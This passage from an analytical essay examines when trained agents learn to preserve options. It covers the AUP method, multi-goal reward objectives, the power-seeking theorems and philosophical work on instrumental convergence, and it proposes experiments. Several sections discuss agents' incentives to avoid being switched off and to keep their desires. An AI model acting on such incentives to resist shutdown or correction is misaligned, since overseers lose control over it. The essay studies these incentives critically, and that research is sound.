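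They then used a reward function that gives 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. With the crate, AUP scored 472 points higher than the ordinary agent, and with the person it scored 495 higher, as expected of a method designed to avoid these side effects. When they reversed the sign of every reward, so that the side effect became desirable, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points lower than the ordinary agent. An agent can't get the crate out of the corner once it has pushed it there, but if it has left the crate alone, it can still push it in after learning that people want this.

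## What training on many goals teaches

The future-task bonus and AUP protect an agent's later options by changing its reward. If the designer adds nothing like this and trains the agent on many goals, whether it learns to keep its options open depends mainly on when it finds out which goal it has. The number of goals matters much less, even though an agent trained on many goals has needed most of its options at one time or another.

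### An average that splits by goal

Let π_g be the policy that the agent follows when someone has given it goal g, and let J(s, g, π_g) be the return it can then expect from the starting state s. The standard objective, as Modirshanechi and colleagues write it, is

J(s, π) = the sum over goals g of p(g) × J(s, g, π_g).

The agent receives g at time zero. In their main analysis, any state can be the goal and all states are equally likely.

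The policy for goal 1 appears in only one term of this sum, so we can maximise each term separately. Each added goal adds a term that rewards competence at that goal. No term rewards the agent for being somewhere from which it could have reached goal 2 during a run with goal 1.

The sum doesn't split if the agent has to act before it knows g. A single policy π then appears in every term, and the designer has to maximise the whole sum at once:

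the maximum over π of the sum over goals g of p(g) × J(s, g, π).

This is the only form in which a move can be best on average but not best for the goal the agent turns out to have.

Training doesn't always produce the best possible agent. An agent that went through the hub for every goal would average 0.81 on the three-goal map, compared with 0.84 for the best agent. Only runs with goal 1 can correct this habit, because going through the hub lowers the reward only for that goal. If goal 1 comes up once in a hundred runs, the habit lowers the average by 0.0009, and the agent may keep it for a very long time. It would seem to value flexibility only because it hadn't finished learning. More training on goal 1 should weaken this habit, but not one that the reward supports.

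Modirshanechi and colleagues compare three kinds of reward, and the objective splits in the same way under each. An agent with a *persistent goal* earns 1 − γ every time it visits the goal. With *exact timing*, it earns 1 for being at the goal at step K. With an *opportunity window*, it earns a discounted reward for first reaching the goal within K steps. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the best policies can differ when moves may fail, because the rewards weight speed and reliability differently. If moves never fail, a policy that takes the shortest path is best for both the persistent goal and the opportunity window.

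An agent can also know its goal but not its deadline. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive at every step, exact timing becomes the same problem as a persistent goal. The agent should then hurry to the goal and stay there, so uncertainty about timing gives it no reason to keep other goals within reach. In the opportunity window, the discount factor drops to zero when the agent arrives, so later tasks have no value by definition.

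### Control over the command

Training on many goals does give an agent more control over its environment, in a sense that Modirshanechi and colleagues make exact. Their measure, *goal sensitivity*, is

the average return when the agent pursues the goal it is rewarded for − the average return when it pursues a goal drawn at random.

An agent that ignores its instructions has a goal sensitivity of zero. For persistent goals and exact timing, they prove that

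average return = goal sensitivity + 1/N,

where N is the number of states. The reason is that an agent can be in only one state at a time. Whatever it does, its chances of being in each of the N states at the deadline add up to 1, so its chance of being at a randomly chosen goal is 1/N. It can do better than this only by going to different places for different goals. Maximising the average return is therefore the same as maximising how strongly the agent's behaviour depends on its instructions.

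Suppose each of the five places on the original map is equally likely to be the goal, and the agent must be at the goal when time runs out.

| Where the agent receives its goal | Steps left | Average success | Goal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Start | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hub | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goal 1 | Any number | 0.2 | 0 |

At the start, with two steps left, the best agent has a goal sensitivity of 0.8. If its goal is goal 1, it enters goal 1, and its sensitivity falls to zero because it can never leave. Training rewards this move. An agent that preferred to stay where its sensitivity is high would not enter goal 1 and would earn less reward.

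Sensitivity is high at the start because the agent would have gone elsewhere if it had received another goal. Sensitivity depends on all the agent's policies taken together, but each run uses only one. So an agent can have as much control as the environment allows and still give up every other option in each run.

The link between performance and sensitivity is weaker for opportunity windows, because an agent can pass through several possible goals in one run. On the version of the map where the agent can return to the start from any goal, a fixed tour visits all five places in seven moves. With a window of seven steps and no discounting, an agent that always takes this tour succeeds every time, even though it ignores its instructions. For this kind of reward, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove only that the average return is at least N/(N − 1) times the sensitivity.

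Designers also train agents to behave in diverse ways before giving them any goals. In *mutual information skill learning*, an agent learns skills that an observer could tell apart by their effects, and the designer later matches each goal to a skill. The agent normally keeps the same skill for a whole run, so this training doesn't reward it for waiting to choose either. The training also may not teach the agent to reach different places. Over three steps on the map, an agent could enter goal 1 directly and stay, wait a step before entering, or go in through the hub. An observer of the whole path could tell these skills apart perfectly, giving 1.58 bits of mutual information, but all three end in goal 1. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring diversity in a way that matches the later task.

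### Why most goals lead through the hub

The theorems on power-seeking compare agents with different goals. Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking a reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions an *orbit*. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first as favour the second.

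A reward function that gives 1 for every step the agent spends in one particular place on the map has an orbit of five members, one for each place. For the three that reward the hub, goal 2 or goal 3, the best first move is to the hub. The best first move is directly to goal 1 if the reward is there, and staying put if the reward is at the start.

The proof for other reward functions swaps the rewards of the hub and goal 1. Once in goal 1, the agent can only stay there, and it can also stay at the hub. So if a reward function makes moving directly to goal 1 better than going to the hub, the swap produces one that makes going to the hub better. Because every reward function that makes the direct move better has such a counterpart, the direct move can't be better under most reward functions. Going to the hub can be, because the hub also leads to goals 2 and 3.

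The same idea applies on a larger scale when agents don't discount future rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions then lead an optimal agent to avoid any particular final state, meaning one where it would stay for good. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can end the game at once, while survival can lead to thousands of other final states. Most reward functions for that world make it optimal to stay alive, although most of them have nothing to do with Pac-Man's score. If being switched off is a final state, most reward functions also give an agent reason to avoid it.

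Each of these agents knows its own reward function, and the move that suits most of them can be wrong for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. Suppose an agent is at a fork, with three equally likely goals ahead. Each road takes one move. The left road ends one move from goals 1 and 2, but goal 3 can't be reached from there. The right road ends two moves from every goal.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Average |
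|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left road | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Right road | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

Two out of three agents that know their goals should go left, but an agent that learns its goal at the end of the road should go right. Someone who saw most agents with known goals give up an option would therefore be wrong to expect the same of an agent still waiting for instructions. Turner and colleagues mention an environment of this sort, in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. A majority depends on how many goals favour a road, while POWER also depends on how much is gained or lost under each goal.

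Even if most reward functions favor keeping options open, a real agent may be unlikely to do so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some members of an orbit much more likely than others to be used. If a company sends 95% of its robots to goal 1, an observer should expect the direct move.

### Random desires

Philosophers have examined the same claim without assuming reinforcement learning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and randomly and independently chooses the value it places on each possible course of history. For any two plans, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, so it seems there can be no tendency towards anything.

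But many plans can share a first step. If the agent cares how it reaches a goal as well as which goal it reaches, it has four plans for reaching a goal on the map without waiting. It can go directly to goal 1, or go through the hub to goal 1, 2 or 3. Each plan is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it goes to the hub three times out of four. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion with a game in which the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. Taking a prize ends the game, and the best prize is unlikely to be the first, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow accepts that randomly chosen desires favour choices that lead to more choices.

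Gallow denies that this amounts to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With up to ten rounds, it has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans will probably risk its life in the first round. The example is artificial, but it shows that having more decisions ahead is different from being safer or more powerful.

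Gallow also finds that the agent somewhat favours plans that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three options, this changes the agent's probability of choosing each from a third to 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds that the agent tends to preserve its desires too. If it can either keep its present desires and choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first, it keeps its present ones two times out of three. As with the hub, keeping its desires leaves the agent with two ways to get something it likes instead of one.

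All of this depends on how we assign probabilities to desires. In reply to commenters on a draft, Gallow defended drawing values independently as the most natural choice and asked critics what they would use instead. But real-world values are rarely independent. For example, a person who wants to visit Rome by train would probably also like to go there by plane.

Tarsney assumes less, requiring only that outcomes are interchangeable, that no pattern of values is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He compares positions by the *lotteries* they make available, meaning the probabilities the agent can give to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. On the map, entering goal 1 leaves the agent with one outcome, while going to the hub leaves it with that outcome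 and two others. If only the final goal matters and no two goals are worth the same, the agent chooses the hub five times out of six. It always does so when it likes goal 2 or 3 best. When it likes goal 1 best, it is indifferent between the two moves because delay carries no penalty, so it chooses the hub half the time.

The share of agents that go to the hub thus varies with the assumptions.

| What varies between agents | Share that go to the hub first |
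|---|---|
| Which of the five places gives a reward at every step | 3/5 |
| Which of the three goals gives a reward, with discounting | 2/3 |
| Independent values for each goal and route, as in Gallow | 3/4 |
| Values for the final goal only, as in Tarsney | 5/6 |

Such comparisons are easier on the map than they usually are, because the hub gives access to every goal. In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can then predict what random agents will do in every case. His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are five possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other four equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 3/7, leaving the others at 1/7 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should rule that one out, because doing so is worth 1 to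 it and the alternative is worth only 6/7. An agent that cares about a single outcome should raise its chance, because that is worth 3/7 and the alternative only 1/4. We therefore can't say which kind of influence gives an agent more power without knowing what kind of thing it wants.

Tarsney thinks the problem matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve when the agent can bring about almost any outcome almost at will. An agent surrounded by strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things, would be harder to predict.

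A tendency that holds for most goals could still be too weak to affect what an agent does. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because trying would demand too much of them and probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. This seems right to me about the theorems, which count the goals that favour a choice but don't measure how much an agent would sacrifice for it.

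### Keeping an unachieved goal within reach

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable*, without averaging over goals, that an agent with even one unachieved goal has reason to avoid any state in which that goal is out of reach. Clark describes this as preserving the agent's *optionality*. If a goal takes time and someone might switch the agent off first, a lower chance of being switched off raises the chance of success, whatever the goal is.

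The argument is sound for the goal the agent actually has. But "optionality" usually means being able to reach many goals, and the argument doesn't support keeping that ability, since an agent that knows it has goal 1 should still enter it directly. Clark partly recognises the difference and says that the theorems about many goals show only that such incentives are typical, while the claim about each goal depends on the agent's need to keep operating.

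How much effort an agent should put into protecting itself depends on how long its goal takes to reach. Suppose it faces a 10% risk of being cut off on each move, and can use one move to reduce the risk to 5% from then on. If its goal is one move away, the precaution lowers its chance of success from 90% to 86%. If the goal is twenty moves away, the precaution raises that chance from 12% to 32%. So an agent with a long project has a much stronger reason to protect itself than an agent with a short one, even if both are equally certain of their goals. Clark also concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's size as well as its direction.

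The argument does not apply to an agent that expects to gain more than it loses from being interrupted, because it thinks people might correct a mistake about its goal or an error in how it pursues that goal. Uncertainty about the goal then weakens the agent's incentive to avoid being switched off, as in the off-switch game.

### Training conditions that do reward open options

For training to reward option preservation, the agent has to act while its instructions still leave several goals possible. Let x be everything the agent knows before its first move. The objective becomes

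the sum over x of p(x) × the maximum over π of the sum over goals g of p(g | x) × J(s, g, π),

where p(g | x) is the probability of goal g given x, and π can respond to anything the agent observes later. This sum splits by *instruction*. If every instruction names exactly one goal, it is the same as the standard objective. If several goals share an instruction, one policy has to serve all of them until the agent finds out more.

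The simplest way to create this situation is to leave the instruction blank and disclose the goal after the first move. The agent should then go to the hub, as in the delayed specification game. Suppose half of the training runs are like this, and the other half name the goal at the outset. The best agent goes to the hub when the instruction is blank and directly to goal 1 when the instruction names it. It averages 0.825, while an agent that always went to the hub would average 0.81. Because the difference is small, training may be slow to teach the agent to treat the two cases differently, and an imperfectly trained agent could still go to the hub when it already knows its goal.

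Training on vague instructions that nobody clarifies teaches an agent to guess quickly. Suppose an instruction means goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability. Going directly to goal 1 is worth 0.45, while going to the hub first and guessing there is worth 0.405. If a clarification arrives after the first move, going to the hub is worth 0.81, and training favours waiting. A designer who wants a careful agent therefore has to include clarifications in training as well as vague instructions.

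People also change their minds. Suppose the instruction names goal 1, but after the first move the person sometimes replaces it with another goal, and only the final goal earns a reward. The agent should go to the hub if the person changes the goal in more than 10% of the runs that start with this instruction. The instruction is clear, so the agent's only reason to keep its options open is that the instruction may change.

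A network may also be unable to tell two goals apart. If it receives a picture of its destination and two doors look the same to it, its policy treats both goals as the same instruction. If the doors still look the same up close, it can only guess. If it can tell them apart from the hub, it learns which door is its goal only when it gets there, so this is a case of late disclosure even though the designer supplied the goal at the first step.

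In other cases the agent infers its goal from context, such as a conversation or the state of a kitchen. Even if the designer knows the goal throughout, training can reward the agent for waiting if the early context fits several goals and the later context shows which one is right. For this to happen, the agent must be able to use the later context before it takes an irreversible step.

A sequence of goals can reward an agent for keeping its options open even if each instruction is clear, as long as each task starts where the last one ended and the return includes rewards from later tasks. A training program can easily break the second condition by ending the return whenever the agent reaches a goal, even if the simulated world isn't reset.

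### Uncertainty that appears only at deployment

An agent may know its goal in every training run and become uncertain only when people use it. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. An agent trained in a limited number of environments can't be sure how a new one works, even if it can observe the current state completely, because what it has learned is consistent with several possibilities. It therefore faces a partially observable problem, which they call an *epistemic POMDP*, even though each training environment was fully observable.

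The same can happen with goals. Suppose that in training, a red flag always meant goal 1, a blue flag goal 2 and a green flag goal 3. A sign at the hub also named the goal, but the agent never needed to read it. After deployment, someone shows the agent a purple flag, which could mean goal 1 or goal 2. If there is a 60% chance that it means goal 1, going directly to goal 1 is worth 0.54, while going to the hub and reading the sign is worth 0.81.

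Nothing in training rewarded the agent for doing this. Its network will produce some response to purple, perhaps the one for red, and the agent may go straight to goal 1 as if the flag had been clear. Training on more colours would make unfamiliar flags rarer, but it wouldn't teach the agent what to do when it meets one. To learn that, it would need some training runs with flags it couldn't identify and a sign it could read in time.

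Results about the best policy may also fail to predict what trained networks do. Clark notes that Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Clark cites Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who address part of this gap. They assume that training leaves an agent with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and argue that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument does not require the agent to be optimal, but their assumption about what it has learned also needs evidence.

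### An experiment on disclosure and carry-over

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying when agents learn their goal and whether their return carries over to a later task, while keeping the maps and the frequency of each goal the same. Both factors could matter on the map with the two-ended room, if the agent can also return to the hub from goals 2 and 3. Entering a wrong goal ends the run. After a success, one of the other two goals becomes the next and final task. As with the first goal, the agent learns it at once in the first two conditions and never in the third.

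The table gives the value of the direct move and then the value of going to the hub. In the first row the agent has goal 1, and in the others the three goals are equally likely.

| When the agent learns its first goal | Return stops at the first goal | Return carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Before its first move | **0.90** or 0.81 | 0.90 or **1.47** |
| After its first move | 0.30 or **0.81** | 0.30 or **1.47** |
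| Never | **0.30** or 0.27 | 0.30 or **0.38** |

If trained agents follow their rewards, only those told their goal late should go to the hub in the first column. In the second column, every group should go there, even the agents that knew their first goal from the start. A study that let the return carry over in every group couldn't detect the effect of disclosure on the first move.

The researchers should train agents on many different maps and test them on new ones, so that the agents can't memorise a route. Some of the test maps should have a hub that looks the same but leads only to goal 1. An agent that goes to the hub to keep goals within reach should stop going once it can see that the other exits are gone. Without this control, it would be easy to mistake a learned association for foresight, as shown by the language-model agent that picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

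Another test would give every agent a clear goal before its first move, with no later task. If those trained with late disclosure still took the detour more often than the others, they would have learned a habit that persists even when there is no reason for it. Lengthening the detour would then measure how strong the habit was. Agents trained on a mixture of early and late disclosure would be the most informative, because they would have had the chance to learn when waiting is useful.

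The same design could test language-model agents with an office task. A person wants a set of files archived, sent to a client or deleted. The agent can act immediately on its best guess, or spend a step copying the files to a folder from which it can do any of the three. The person says which they want in the first message, after the agent's first action, or not at all. Researchers could then count how often the agent copies the files first, and how often it sends or deletes them before it knows what the person wants.

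Experimenters should run the task both with and without the chance to ask questions. On the original map, if the agent can spend a step asking for its goal, asking at the start is worth 0.756 and asking at the hub is worth 0.729, so the best agent asks before it moves and then takes the shortest path. An agent could therefore score perfectly on a test that allowed early questions without ever having to keep its options open. To show whether it would keep them open, some runs must make it act before anyone can answer.
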